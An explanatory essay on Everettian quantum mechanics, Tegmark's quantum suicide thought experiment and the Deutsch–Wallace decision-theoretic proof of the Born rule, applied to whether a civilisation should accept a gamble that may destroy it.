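# Many-worlds reasoning and quantum suicide in gambles that could end a civilisation

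## Branches, weights and the quantum suicide thought experiment

The Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, also called the many-worlds interpretation, holds that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own course of events, or branch. The American physicist Hugh Everett III proposed it in his doctoral work at Princeton in 1957. Since the 1980s physicists and philosophers have argued over an awkward consequence. If a quantum event settles whether a person dies, then on Everett's view that person dies in some branches and lives on in others. A believer may therefore seem to have nothing to fear, because somebody will always be left who remembers surviving. The same reasoning extends to a civilisation that stakes its existence on a quantum event for a large gain. Whether a believer in many worlds has any reason to take such a gamble depends on how much the branches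 with nobody left in them should count.

### Measuring a spin

A silver atom has a property called spin. An instrument that measures it along the vertical axis only ever gives one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement, though, the atom can be in a superposition, a state that has both results in it:

α |up⟩ + β |down⟩

The numbers α and β are amplitudes. The two parts of a superposition can interfere, with their amplitudes adding in some places and cancelling in others, so a superposition is more than ignorance about which result will occur.

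The state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation when the atom is left undisturbed. Nobody has ever seen an instrument pointing both ways at once, so textbooks add a second process, in which the state collapses at random to one of its parts when someone measures the atom. The Born rule gives the probabilities as |α|² for up and |β|² for down.

Everett dropped the collapse. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, boils the view down to one postulate, that all isolated systems obey the Schrödinger equation. The universe as a whole is an isolated system, so its state never collapses. An observer who meets an atom that is definitely up ends by having seen up, and one who meets an atom that is definitely down ends by having seen down. The equation acts on each part of a sum separately, so an observer who meets the superposition ends in this state:

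α |up⟩ |she saw up⟩ + β |down⟩ |she saw down⟩

Each part holds an observer with a definite memory of one result, and both observers remember setting up the same measurement. These parts are called branches, which are effectively separate courses of events into which the quantum state divides. They separate through decoherence, as air, light and everything else nearby pick up traces of the result until the two parts can no longer noticeably interfere. Everett did not postulate a moment at which the world splits, though readers often suppose he did. Tegmark insists on this point, and Wilson (2012), in *The human story behind Everettian quantum mechanics*, finds the same thing in the archive material that Peter Byrne unearthed for his 2010 biography of Everett. Wilson also quotes Everett's thesis notes, which describe all worlds as "equally 'real'", even those that contain no observers. Such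 worlds include branches in which everyone has died.

Many physicists do not accept any of this. Kent (2011), in *The Many Worlds of Hugh Everett III*, a review of Byrne's book, thinks it unlikely that anyone will turn Everett's vision into a coherent theory that can explain experimental data. The question about gambles is what someone should do if they do accept the many-worlds view.

### How much a branch weighs

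Suppose a physicist prepares the atom with an amplitude of about 0.95 for up and about 0.32 for down. The squares are 0.9 and 0.1. On the textbook view, these are the chances of the two results. On Everett's view, both results occur, and the squares are the weights of the two branches. A branch's weight, which some authors call "measure" and others "intensity", is the squared size of its amplitude. The weights of all the branches sum to one, and further splitting divides a branch's weight without changing the total. Mallah (2009) points out in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* that if a person's life branches N ways and none of the successors dies, their total weight is the same as the person's weight before the branching.

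Weight is different from the number of branches. If the physicist measures ten atoms prepared in this way, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ups and downs, and on Everett's view every one of them occurs. Only 56 of them, about 5 per cent, contain eight or more ups, but those 56 carry 93 per cent of the weight. Real laboratory records resemble these high-weight sequences, so a believer in many worlds who wants to make sense of the evidence for quantum mechanics has to give weight the role that probability has on the textbook view. In Everettian terms, the Born rule is that the probability of an outcome equals its branch weight.

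It is much less clear what entitles a believer in many worlds to call one outcome nine times as probable as the other if both are certain to occur. Everett thought he had dealt with this. By Kent's account, he proved that any probability-like function over branches must take the Born form if it meets certain mathematically appealing conditions. Kent considers this a much easier problem than the one Everett claimed to be solving, and only tangentially relevant to it. In the best-known modern attempt, David Deutsch and David Wallace argue from how a rational agent would bet. The problem matters here because anyone who doubts that weight is probability may also doubt that a heavy branch full of dead people should count for more than a light branch with survivors.

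### Tegmark's thought experiment

The leading interpretations of quantum mechanics predict the same result for every experiment performed so far, which is one reason practically minded physicists take little interest in choosing between them. The cosmologist Max Tegmark looked for an experiment that would distinguish them and could think of only one. He described it in a conference paper dated September 1997, which a journal published in 1998.

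In the quantum suicide thought experiment, a quantum event with two equally weighted outcomes determines whether an observer is killed before she could notice anything or left unharmed. The procedure runs n times in all.

On a collapse interpretation, she has a one in two chance of surviving each round, so her chance of being alive after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. On Everett's view, ten rounds leave one branch, with a weight of 1/1,024, in which she is alive and remembers ten harmless outcomes. In branches with nearly all the remaining weight, anybody watching has seen her die.

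Tegmark concluded that, under many worlds, the experimenter is certain to find herself unharmed, since exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after each round. He also concluded that after surviving ten rounds, she will judge collapse interpretations to be wrong, at a confidence level of about 99.9 per cent. She can't convince anyone else, though, because to a bystander her survival has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under either view and so favours neither.

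This is a thought experiment, and it gives nobody a reason to risk their life. Most defenders of many worlds who have written about it reject its conclusion. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent philosophy paper, lists many prominent examples, including the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace. Tegmark himself came to expect only the ordinary odds of survival in his 2014 book *Our Mathematical Universe*. Even Turchin, who is far more sympathetic to the idea than most, concedes in *Forever and Again* (2018) that most scientists who discuss it set out to disprove it. He opens with a disclaimer that the idea is a strong argument against suicide, not for it, and urges anyone thinking about suicide to seek professional help.

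*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* calls the two camps immortalists and mortalists. Immortalists hold that a believer in many worlds should expect to survive the experiment, and mortalists deny this. The paper separates that dispute from the one about evidence. Someone could deny beforehand that they should expect to survive and still hold that a survivor has learned something about physics.

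The dispute about evidence is over what the survivor has learned. If she has learned that somebody with her memories is alive after ten rounds, her observation counts heavily for many worlds, which made that certain, while a single collapsing world gave it 1 chance in 1,024. Papineau replies that she has learned something more specific, that *she* is the survivor, and that this was no more likely on many worlds than on any rival view. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* questions what "she" means here. Someone who measures a spin and sees up could have found herself seeing down, but the survivor could not have found herself dead. It is therefore hard to say what "I am the survivor" adds to "there is a survivor" unless some further fact, beyond body and psychology, makes a person who she is. Papineau and those who think like him would rather not believe in such facts. They would also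 rather not give up the popular idea that a multitude of universes explains why the constants of physics permit life, but the paper argues that Papineau's reasoning, applied consistently, would rule out that explanation too.

Mallah reaches the mortalist answer without relying on personal identity. If 200 out of ten billion people go through one round, about 100 of them survive whether there is one world or many. The share of all observers who are survivors is therefore about the same on both views, and finding oneself among them is not evidence for either. He allows an exception for an observer who was the only one ever to exist and who survived many rounds, because in a single world there would most likely have been nobody left to make the observation. But the exception does not help that observer decide whether to go on, since one more round would still halve the weight of the branches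 in which they are alive. Such evidence arrives only after the choice, and a gamble has to be judged before it, so the first of Tegmark's conclusions is the one that matters from here on.

### Earlier versions, and what Everett believed

Tegmark made the idea famous but did not originate it. Turchin credits the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988), Bruno Marchal (1991) and the physicist Euan Squires (1994). The 1994 date is for the second edition of Squires's book. The first came out in 1986, and Mallah thinks the book may contain the first published mention of the idea. The early literature is thin partly because many physicists kept quiet, according to Mallah. He says they did so either because the idea sounded too crazy or because they feared what might happen if it spread, and he counts himself among those who were afraid.

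Everett's own opinion is known only from hearsay. Kent notes that he published nothing on quantum theory after his doctoral work, and Turchin says that he never stated the immortality idea in public. Mallah reports that Everett believed it, possibly as early as 1957, and cites a biographer, Eugene Shikhovtsev. *Biographical sketch of Hugh Everett III* (Shikhovtsev and Ford, 2003) does say Everett was sure that his consciousness would follow whichever path avoided death, but this comes from one man, Keith Lynch, recalling the years 1979 and 1980. Byrne reports that Everett talked about quantum suicide in private, but thinks it unlikely that he believed in the immortality, since quantum suicide guarantees only that most of one's copies die. One person's memory of conversations late in Everett's life is weak evidence for what he thought in 1957, and Byrne's doubt is partly a judgment about what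 a rational man would want. The question probably cannot be settled now, and the answer has little bearing on whether the reasoning is any good.

### A gamble with a civilisation

Everett spent his working life outside physics, as a military consultant. According to Kent, he worked out optimal strategies for deterring or fighting a large-scale nuclear war. Wilson finds this chilling because, if Everett was even roughly right about both physics and nuclear strategy, then in countless worlds nuclear war has mutilated or extinguished life on planets just like this one.

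An existential gamble is a choice that may destroy an agent and its civilisation, in exchange for a chance of a large gain. It differs from Tegmark's case in two ways. First, the agent can win a prize, while Tegmark's observer could gain only knowledge. Second, losing leaves no bystanders to grieve. In the one-person case, concern for bystanders would be enough to stop most people, whatever they believed about branches.

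The example used throughout is a civilisation that can either keep the world it has, which is worth 1, or take a quantum gamble triggered by the atom described above. In a branch of weight 0.9, the gamble destroys everyone painlessly and at once, an outcome worth 0. In a branch of weight 0.1, it produces a world worth 5. These figures are stipulated to make the prize large and the odds bad, so that different ways of valuing the gamble give different results.

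Born-weighted expected utility adds up weight times utility over all the branches, with the destroyed ones included:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

That is less than 1, so an agent who values outcomes this way declines the gamble. Someone who believes in a single world and treats 0.9 as the probability of destruction does the same calculation and also declines.

The survivor-only rule averages utility over the branches in which the agent survives, after rescaling their weights so that they sum to one. There is only one such branch here. Its weight of 0.1 becomes 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, and the gamble is worth

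1 × 5 = 5

An agent with this rule accepts, and thinks it a bargain.

Both calculations use the same physics, weights and utilities. If w is the weight of survival and G is the value of the prize, the first calculation gives w × G, since destruction is worth 0. The second gives G whatever the value of w, so the second agent would be just as pleased with the gamble if the surviving branch had a weight of one in a million. Pricing destruction below 0 doesn't change the second result, because, as *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* notes, an immortalist discards the branch altogether rather than scoring oblivion at zero. If destruction is worth minus a million, the first figure falls to about minus 900,000, while the second is still 5.

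## Why a believer in many worlds should bet as before: the Deutsch–Wallace theorem

In Everett's physics, the outcomes of the example gamble have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but nothing in the physics requires anyone to multiply utilities by those weights. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational believer in many worlds who knows an outcome's weight is p must nevertheless act as if its probability were p. If he is right, a believer in many worlds and a believer in a single chancy world will make the same bets whenever they want the same things.

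Deutsch wrote that such an argument derives a "tends to" from a "does". His proof was informal and relied on an unstated premise. A few years later, the philosopher David Wallace identified this premise and called it measurement neutrality, the assumption that a rational agent does not mind how an apparatus measures a quantity, as long as it measures it. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, then gave a formal proof from more basic axioms, which imply measurement neutrality. The proof reappears in his 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse*. Mandolesi (2017), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, regards these axioms and this proof as the approach's strongest defence.

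### What ordinary decision theory leaves open

Decision theory already had theorems of this kind. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among bets meet certain conditions, the agent acts as if it assigned a utility to every prize and a probability to every outcome, then chose the bet with the highest expected utility. One condition is that the agent prefers a to c if it prefers a to b and b to c. Another is that it prefers a to b if it will do better with a whatever happens.

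Savage's theorem does not tell the agent which probabilities to use. Someone who bets on an ordinary coin as though heads had a probability of 99 per cent breaks none of the theorem's conditions. Most philosophers who take this approach add a postulate, which David Lewis called the Principal Principle, that people who know the objective chances should bet in line with them. Wallace thinks a believer in many worlds can prove the link between weight and betting that everyone else has to assume. He also defends many worlds by arguing that if a believer in one world cannot justify their probability rule, it is odd to reject many worlds for lacking a justification.

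### The axioms

Wallace's agent knows that the Everett interpretation is true, knows the branch weights, and has to choose among bets on a quantum measurement. Without collapse, preparing the atom, measuring it and paying out are all ordinary physical processes, so a whole bet is a single smooth transformation of the quantum state, which Wallace calls an act. A reward is a class of outcomes among which the agent is indifferent. For example, receiving a million dollars is the same reward whatever the colour of the cheque.

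*Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (Greaves, 2003) argues that choosing between bets matters even if every outcome of the chosen bet occurs, because the bets the agent turned down do not take place. Readers sometimes object that choosing is pointless if everything happens anyway, but Greaves answers that this confuses the outcomes of a bet with the bets themselves.

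Four of the axioms concern which acts are available. The agent can always perform an act that gives all its future selves any given reward (reward availability). It can split its branch into any number of branches with any weights that sum to one (branching availability). It can discard the record of how it got a reward, so that two branches with different histories and the same reward end in the same state (erasure). If an act is available, so are all acts sufficiently close to it (problem continuity).

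Wallace expects little controversy here. Physicists can prepare quantum systems in arbitrary states, and people can always hand over cash. Erasure amounts to throwing the apparatus away after the payout without noting the result. Problem continuity reflects the fact that no agent controls every microscopic detail of an act.

The other six axioms limit what a rational agent may prefer. One of them, Ordering, requires preferences to form a consistent ranking. Wallace defends it by arguing that, outside a few artificial cases, nobody could formulate and act on preferences that violate it.

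The proof relies mainly on diachronic consistency, the requirement that an agent not be in conflict with its later selves. Suppose an agent performs some act, and in each resulting branch its later self will choose between two further acts. If no later self prefers the second act to the first, the agent must not prefer the plan that ends in the second acts to the plan that ends in the first. If, in addition, at least one later self in a branch that matters at all strictly prefers the first act, the agent must strictly prefer the plan that ends in the first acts.

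Wallace accepts that people sometimes come into conflict with their later selves, as when someone asks a friend not to let them order a third glass of wine. He even accepts that someone could make a copy of themselves, send it to do a dangerous job and stop it from shirking, which would be callous but not irrational. But branching happens at least trillions of times a second. An agent in conflict with its later selves that often could not carry out any plan and so, he argues, would not be an agent.

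Microstate indifference, which Wallace later called macrostate indifference, means that the agent does not care which exact quantum state it ends up in within a class of macroscopically similar states. The agent could not control which of them it reached anyway.

Branching indifference means that if a measurement multiplies an agent's future selves but leaves their rewards unchanged, the agent does not care whether it happens. Many readers find this hard to accept, because the number of one's successors seems a natural thing to care about. Wallace replies that no such number exists, and Greaves, who disagrees with him on other points, agrees. Decoherence separates branches only approximately, so how many there are depends on how finely one divides the quantum state. A slightly different division can enormously change the number of branches with a given result while barely changing their total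 weight.

State supervenience requires the agent's preferences to depend only on the physical state that an act produces, not on how anyone describes the act or how the state came about. Solution continuity requires that an agent who strictly prefers one act to another still does so after sufficiently small changes to both. Wallace again justifies this on physical grounds, because an agent whose preferences jumped at an exact point would have to distinguish between acts with infinite precision.

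### From equal branches to unequal ones

The proof starts with an atom whose amplitudes α and β are equal. Bet A pays a reward if the spin is up, and bet B pays the same reward if it is down. The two bets lead to these states:

A: α |up⟩ |reward⟩ + β |down⟩ |nothing⟩

B: α |up⟩ |nothing⟩ + β |down⟩ |reward⟩

In every branch, the agent's later self now discards the record of the spin. Write |0⟩ for what is left of the record in the rewarded branch and |0′⟩ for what is left of it in the other:

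A, then erasure: α |0⟩ |reward⟩ + β |0′⟩ |nothing⟩

B, then erasure: β |0⟩ |reward⟩ + α |0′⟩ |nothing⟩

Since α equals β, these are the same state, and by state supervenience the agent is indifferent between them. Erasure changes nobody's reward, so by branching indifference the later selves do not mind whether it happens. By diachronic consistency, the agent before the measurement must also be indifferent between A and A with erasure, and likewise between B and B with erasure. By ordering, the agent is therefore indifferent between A and B, treating up and down alike because their weights are equal.

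A fair die has a similar symmetry, but in a deterministic world with a single outcome, something about the throw must break that symmetry for the die to land on a particular face. The argument then needs probabilities for the different ways of throwing the die, and probabilities are what it was meant to derive. On Everett's view all the results occur, so nothing has to break the symmetry. Wallace thinks this is why the proof works only for many worlds.

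Someone who gives every branch equal importance could accept everything so far. The argument parts company with them when the weights are unequal. Bet C pays on a branch of weight 2/3. Bet D uses a system with three equally weighted results and pays on two of them:

C: √(2/3) |+⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/3) |−⟩ |nothing⟩

D: √(1/3) |+⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/3) |0⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/3) |−⟩ |nothing⟩

The winner of bet C can make a further measurement with two equally weighted results, neither of which affects the reward. This splits the winner's branch into two, each with an amplitude of √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3). There are now three branches of equal weight, two of them with the reward, which is what bet D produces once erasure has removed the labels. The winner does not care whether the extra measurement happens, so before the bet the agent must be indifferent between C and D. The agent must therefore value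 a reward on one branch of weight 2/3 the same as that reward on two of three equally weighted branches.

The same step works for an atom with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The heavier branch, up, divides into nine branches of weight 0.1, so a bet on up becomes a bet on nine of ten equally weighted results.

Wallace's general proof also covers weights that are not simple fractions. He starts with any two acts that agree on the weight of each reward. He then divides each act's branches in the same proportions as the other act's branches, until the two lists of branches match in both reward and weight. Erasure then turns them into the same state, so the agent must be indifferent between the two acts.

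Two further results, Nullity and Dominance, follow. Nullity means the agent may ignore an outcome only if its weight is zero. If the agent did not care what happened in some branch of weight 0.9, it would not care about a part of that branch with weight 0.1. By the previous result, it then could not care about any branch of weight 0.1. Ten such branches make up its whole future, so it would care about nothing. Dominance means that if two acts offer the same two rewards, the agent must prefer the one that puts more weight on the better reward.

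The utilities come last. Give the best reward a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any reward in between, there is exactly one weight u at which the agent is indifferent between having that reward for certain and having the best reward on a branch of weight u with the worst everywhere else. Wallace defines the reward's utility as u. An act with all three rewards then reduces to an act with two, because the later selves who hold the middle reward would willingly exchange it for such a bet. The total weight on the best reward becomes

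w(best) + w(middle) × u

This is the act's expected utility, calculated with branch weights in place of probabilities. By dominance, the agent must prefer whichever act has the higher expected utility.

### The theorem applied to the example gamble

To apply the theorem, we treat destruction as one more outcome. It is the worst of the three, the prize is the best, and the present world lies between them. On a scale from 0 for destruction to 1 for the prize, the present world has a utility of 0.2.

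In Wallace's scheme, calling the prize five times as valuable as the present world means that the agent would be indifferent between keeping what it has and taking a gamble with a survival weight of 0.2. The gamble on offer has a survival weight of only 0.1, so by dominance the agent must decline it. On the original scale, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, while the present world is worth 1. At these weights, the agent should accept only if the prize is worth more than ten times as much as the present world.

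The survivor-only agent accepts the gamble at any survival weight above zero, so it has no such point of indifference. When it values the prize at 5, it must be using some other scale, perhaps one based on bets in which nobody dies. It also violates nullity by ignoring a branch of weight 0.9. But in Wallace's bets, someone receives a payoff in every branch. Diachronic consistency ties an agent's present preferences to those of its later selves, and a destroyed branch contains no later self. Treating destruction as an ordinary outcome therefore needs a separate argument.

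### Uncertainty about the future, or care for each branch

What the agent's "probabilities" measure is a separate question, because an agent who is about to measure a spin and knows that both results will occur does not seem to be uncertain about anything.

The philosopher Simon Saunders argued in 1998 that she should be uncertain all the same. She will have two successors, one who sees up and one who sees down. He reasoned that she cannot expect to experience nothing, since she survives as both, or to experience both results at once, since no one will have that experience. She should therefore expect one result or the other, and she cannot know which. On this reading, the weights measure her uncertainty about which successor she will become.

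Greaves rejects this. She says a person must be ignorant of some fact to be uncertain, and here no such fact exists. The woman will see up, and she will also see down, though nobody will see both together. After the measurement, but before looking at the dial, each successor can wonder which of the two she is. Greaves grants that a believer could base the case for the Born rule on that later uncertainty, but thinks this indirect argument obscures the real reason for the preference.

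Greaves thinks the real reason is care for one's future successors. She starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that what matters in survival is the existence of future people with the right psychological and causal connections to oneself. If there are several, a person has reason to care about them all. Greaves imagines a woman who hates olives deciding whether to sign a form. If she signs, her spin-up successor will be force-fed olives and her spin-down successor will receive chocolate. If she does not, nobody will be fed anything. The woman knows exactly what each choice leads to, but she still has to decide how much one successor's olives count against the other's chocolate. The weights settle this by serving as her degrees of care for each future branch.

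The caring reading suits the question of a civilisation's future fairly well. Greaves notes that the relation that matters can hold between whole branches rather than between people, so the theory no longer appears to be about self-interest. People who ask "Which successor will I become?" may be tempted to leave out the branches that contain no successor. That temptation doesn't arise when they ask how much each branch matters, because they can care about a branch in which a civilisation has ended even if no one is there to experience it.

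However, the caring reading weakens Deutsch's original proof. If the woman cares about her successors, measurement neutrality is no longer obvious, because two ways of measuring the same quantity may produce very different patterns of branching. Greaves rejects equal care for every branch because the number of branches is undefined, but she does not think measurement neutrality can serve as a starting point. She proposes that believers accept the Born rule as "something of a primitive". She admits that someone who refused to care about weight would be perfectly consistent. Such people would tend to die out in high-weight branches, but the weight of those branches would not matter to them.

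Wallace's 2009 proof answers part of this, since it derives measurement neutrality instead of assuming it. But the proof now relies on branching indifference, which Wallace again defends by arguing that branches have no definite number. This deals with an agent who wants to count its successors, but it doesn't explain why an agent that cannot count branches should care about their weight. The rest of the explanation has to come from the other axioms.

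### Agents who break the rules

According to Mandolesi, the early critics, including Mallah, variously called the reasoning circular, questioned the assumptions, proposed rival strategies, or doubted that the result meant what Deutsch thought it did. In *Has the Born rule been proven?*, Finkelstein (2009) proposes three rival agents and argues that all are rational.

Finkelstein's Egalitarian wants its descendants to fare as equally as possible. Given equal weights, it prefers a bet that pays $2 or $3 to one that pays $1 or $4, although both average $2.50. Wallace could accommodate much of this preference in the utility function, as he does in reply to a similar complaint about fairness from the philosopher Huw Price. But Finkelstein uses the Egalitarian to challenge diachronic consistency. The Egalitarian wants its grandchildren in different branches to fare equally, while each of its children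 cares only about its own, so the grandparent and the children can disagree. Finkelstein sees nothing irrational in that. He adds that followers of the Born rule also have a concern their descendants lack, because they care about the weights of the branches ahead, but nobody knows or cares about the weight of the branch they are already in.

That comparison is not quite fair to Wallace, because a follower of the Born rule never has to overrule its later selves. Finkelstein's next point is harder to answer. Branching may happen trillions of times a second, but agents do not make decisions that often. Wallace's axiom forbids all conflict, but his defence of it is an argument only against constant conflict. This matters for existential gambles because they are rare. An agent could follow the Born rule in everyday life and depart from it only where the losing branches contain nobody, with little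 effect on its ability to make and carry out ordinary plans.

The Optimist judges a bet only by its largest reward. One version dies of disappointment immediately in any branch where it does not receive that reward. All its surviving descendants therefore have the best outcome, and Finkelstein asks why it should care about the other branches. In the example gamble, it considers only the reward of 5 and accepts, as the survivor-only agent does.

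Solution continuity rules out the Optimist. The Optimist prefers $1 for certain to nothing for certain, yet is indifferent between $1 for certain and a bet that pays $1 with weight ε and nothing otherwise, however small ε is. It therefore prefers the certain $1 only when ε is exactly zero, and no agent can tell exactly zero from very nearly zero. Finkelstein accepts this physical limit but denies that it matters, because Wallace's title announces a proof, not a practical guide to choosing bets. But it seems fair to ask what an agent can act on when someone actually has to decide about a gamble.

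Finkelstein's Stoic exploits this limit on precision. It reasons that every bet leads to some tiny branch in which all the money in the universe tunnels into its pocket. It expects to end up in that branch whatever it chooses, so it is indifferent among all bets. These preferences satisfy all of Wallace's axioms and also his theorem, with a utility function that gives every reward the same value. Yet the Stoic would rather receive a dollar than not, and in that sense it ignores the Born rule completely. Finkelstein points out that Wallace cannot dismiss the tunnelling branch as improbable, because the proof is supposed to establish what counts as improbable.

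To exclude the Stoic, Wallace would need to add the premise that an agent who prefers one reward to another also prefers to choose it. Most people would grant this modest premise. But Finkelstein took the original aim to be a derivation of the Born rule from many-worlds physics alone, and the proof does not meet that standard. A Stoic civilisation would have no reason to accept or decline the gamble.

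According to Wallace, another philosopher of physics, Tim Maudlin, has gone further and argued in seminars that any transitive ordering of acts is rationally acceptable, because Everettian physics is deterministic and transitivity is the only axiom needed for decisions without uncertainty. Wallace answers that even in a fully predictable world, a person whose plans conflict with their later wishes cannot act effectively, and a person who ranks one state of affairs differently under two descriptions is confused. That defends diachronic consistency and state supervenience well enough, but Maudlin could accept both as useful habits and still deny that it is irrational for a civilisation to depart from them once.

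### Faults in the formal proof

Mandolesi checks the mathematics and leaves the justification of the axioms for later work. He says nobody had yet criticised the formal proof in detail, perhaps because it is so hard to follow. He finds a number of errors and omissions, most of them easy to repair. For instance, one of Wallace's conditions on the available acts gives absurd results unless it applies only to events that do not overlap.

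Mandolesi thinks that macrostate indifference conflates three principles. Wallace's informal statement is about microscopic details, while the version that would be useful in the proof is about rewards. The formal version mixes the two and, in his view, is neither justified nor useful. This flaw matters little, because Mandolesi obtains the same results without the axiom. Wallace's formal statement of branching indifference is also broader than the name suggests, since it requires the agent to be indifferent to any act that leaves its reward unchanged, whether or not the act involves branching. The proof needs this breadth because it also applies the axiom to erasures.

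Another gap affects nullity. Wallace treats it as obvious that an agent who can ignore each of two events can ignore them together. The result about ignoring a branch of weight 0.9 uses this step when it adds up ten branches that do not matter. The step is valid in ordinary decision theory, because an agent's act in one event does not limit its acts in another. Quantum acts are unitary, so what happens in one part of the state constrains what happens in the rest, and the usual proof does not carry over. Mandolesi suggests corrections and adds an axiom to Wallace's list. None of his findings suggests that the Born rule is the wrong answer. He calls preferences that meet the axioms "Wallacean" rather than "rational".

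### An argument that no derivation can work

In *Against Many Worlds* (July 2026), Adlam and Barandes argue that the details of such proofs hardly matter, because the many-worlds interpretation cannot account for the Born rule at all. A theory can postulate a law, deduce it, or infer it from past experience, and they argue that none of these works for the Born rule in many worlds.

A believer who postulates the Born rule has to say what the probabilities apply to. The basic laws of the many-worlds interpretation do not mention branches, instruments or observers, which emerge from what those laws describe. Adlam and Barandes compare adding a postulate about such emergent things to deriving tables and chairs from chemistry and then decreeing that they are yellow. If branches were basic, the interpretation would lose the simplicity that is its main attraction.

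A believer cannot derive probability from premises that contain none, so any deduction of the Born rule needs some principle about belief or rationality. Symmetry is not enough, because a dartboard's symmetry doesn't tell us where a dart is likely to land unless we know something about how people throw, and on the many-worlds view nothing corresponds to the throw. The same objection applies to several other derivations that start from symmetry, including those of the physicist Wojciech Zurek and of Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll.

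Adlam and Barandes ask Deutsch and Wallace why anyone should be rational in the recommended way. The natural answer is that it makes success more probable, but no one can give that answer until probability has been derived. There are also branches in which people ignore all the advice and prosper. Adlam and Barandes call these people Costanza agents, after the character in *Seinfeld* who does the opposite of what good sense tells him. Nor can a believer reply that anyone who departs from the Born rule is certain to lose money to a clever bookmaker, because in some branches the bookmaker inexplicably fails to collect. Dismissing those branches as too slight to matter assumes what was to be proved.

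Past experience cannot justify treating a branch's weight as a probability either. Induction depends on the future resembling the past, which scientists have to assume and which might be true in a single world. On the many-worlds view, every pattern of past results is followed, in some branch, by nearly every pattern of future results, so the assumption could not be true of observers in general unless weight already counted as probability.

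Wallace had addressed part of this before. He supposes that a government claims to watch one person in ten million, while its critics say it watches tens of thousands of people. He argues that anyone who finds they are being watched should conclude that the government is lying. If it is telling the truth, the five or six people it watches in Britain will be misled, but Wallace says their bad luck does not make the strategy irrational. The analogy is good, but it relies on treating a small fraction as a small probability, which Adlam and Barandes do not accept.

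Wallace defends the axioms of his 2009 proof by arguing that without them nobody could act coherently at all, not that they bring success. The bookmaker argument plays no part in that proof, so the criticism of that argument does not undermine the proof. The demand that a principle of rationality raise the probability of success is also hard to meet if there is only one world, where philosophers simply postulate the link between chance and belief. Greaves, following David Papineau, calls this sort of demand a double standard.

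That reply does not answer the argument about induction. A believer in one world assumes something that could be true, whereas a believer in many worlds, if Adlam and Barandes are right, needs an assumption that could not be. Their case still depends on the failure of the deductive route, because if a theorem had established that weight acts as probability, weight would supply the missing assumption. The dispute therefore depends on whether diachronic consistency and the related axioms are requirements of rationality or only describe a sensible kind of agent.

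### If the theorem fails

If the theorem failed, a believer in many worlds would lose one proof that they must decline the gamble. That alone would not give a civilisation a reason to gamble, because it would leave open what the believer should do.

Such a failure does not affect Greaves's position. She holds that a rational believer should care about branches in proportion to their weight, whether or not anyone can prove it, so such a believer still values the gamble at 0.5.

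If Adlam and Barandes are right, the failure is more serious, but it undermines belief in many worlds before it undermines the case against gambling. Without some connection between a branch's weight and how strongly an agent should expect it, the interpretation predicts little more than that each possible result will occur somewhere, and no experimental result could support it. An agent who followed the argument to its end would stop believing in many worlds and decline the gamble, as any believer in a single world does.

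An agent could believe in many worlds, perhaps for the simplicity of the physics, and still deny that reason requires any particular attitude to weight. Such an agent could accept or decline the gamble without making a logical mistake, but could not claim that physics supports the survivor-only rule. When there are several surviving branches, that rule also averages over them by weight, so the agent would have to explain why weight matters among survivors but not when comparing survivors with the dead.

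## How much caution the Born rule preserves

An agent that follows the Born rule declines the example gamble because the prize is only five times as good as what it already has. If the prize were twenty times as good, the gamble would be worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 times what the agent already has, and the agent would accept it even though its civilisation would end in branches with a total weight of 0.9. The Deutsch–Wallace theorem allows this because it determines how much each branch's weight should count but lets the agent decide how good each outcome is.

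### The same utilities, the same choices

Wallace gives the example of a homeowner who could swap their house for a 0.1 per cent chance of owning Microsoft, and who may reasonably refuse. Microsoft is worth far more than a thousand houses, so someone who valued every dollar equally would make the trade. Most people wouldn't, because their first house matters to them much more than their thousandth. Decision theorists represent this with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as wealth grows, and call someone with such a function risk-averse. Someone whose utility rises in proportion to wealth is risk-neutral.

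So far, the figures in the example gamble have served as utilities. Let them now measure an amount of good, such as the number of thriving planets. A risk-neutral agent compares 0.1 × 20 = 2 with 1 and accepts. An agent whose utility is the square root of the amount compares

0.9 × √0 + 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45

with √1 = 1 and declines. It would accept only if the prize were more than 100 planets, since √100 = 10. An agent that thought no future could be as much as ten times as good as the present would decline whatever the prize.

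A believer in many worlds who follows the Born rule makes the same bets as a believer in one world with the same utilities. The theorem therefore gives someone who comes to believe in many worlds no reason to become more or less careful. A post on the LessWrong forum, *ethical implications of the quantum multiverse*, likewise argues that many worlds should not change anyone's decisions, though it may change how they feel about events in their lives.

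### Double or nothing with the Earth

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance of making everything disappear. Cowen also asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried had just agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce, and had said he felt "very strongly" that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare.

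In the transcript of *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, from Conversations with Tyler, Bankman-Fried never explicitly agrees to the gamble. He first assumes that the two Earths are in non-interacting universes. Otherwise, people might have colonised the second one anyway, and copying the Earth would not double the value. He also asks how anyone could know that the game really worked this way, but sets that aside to consider the pure hypothetical. Cowen takes this as agreement and asks whether he would end up gambling everything into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replies that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

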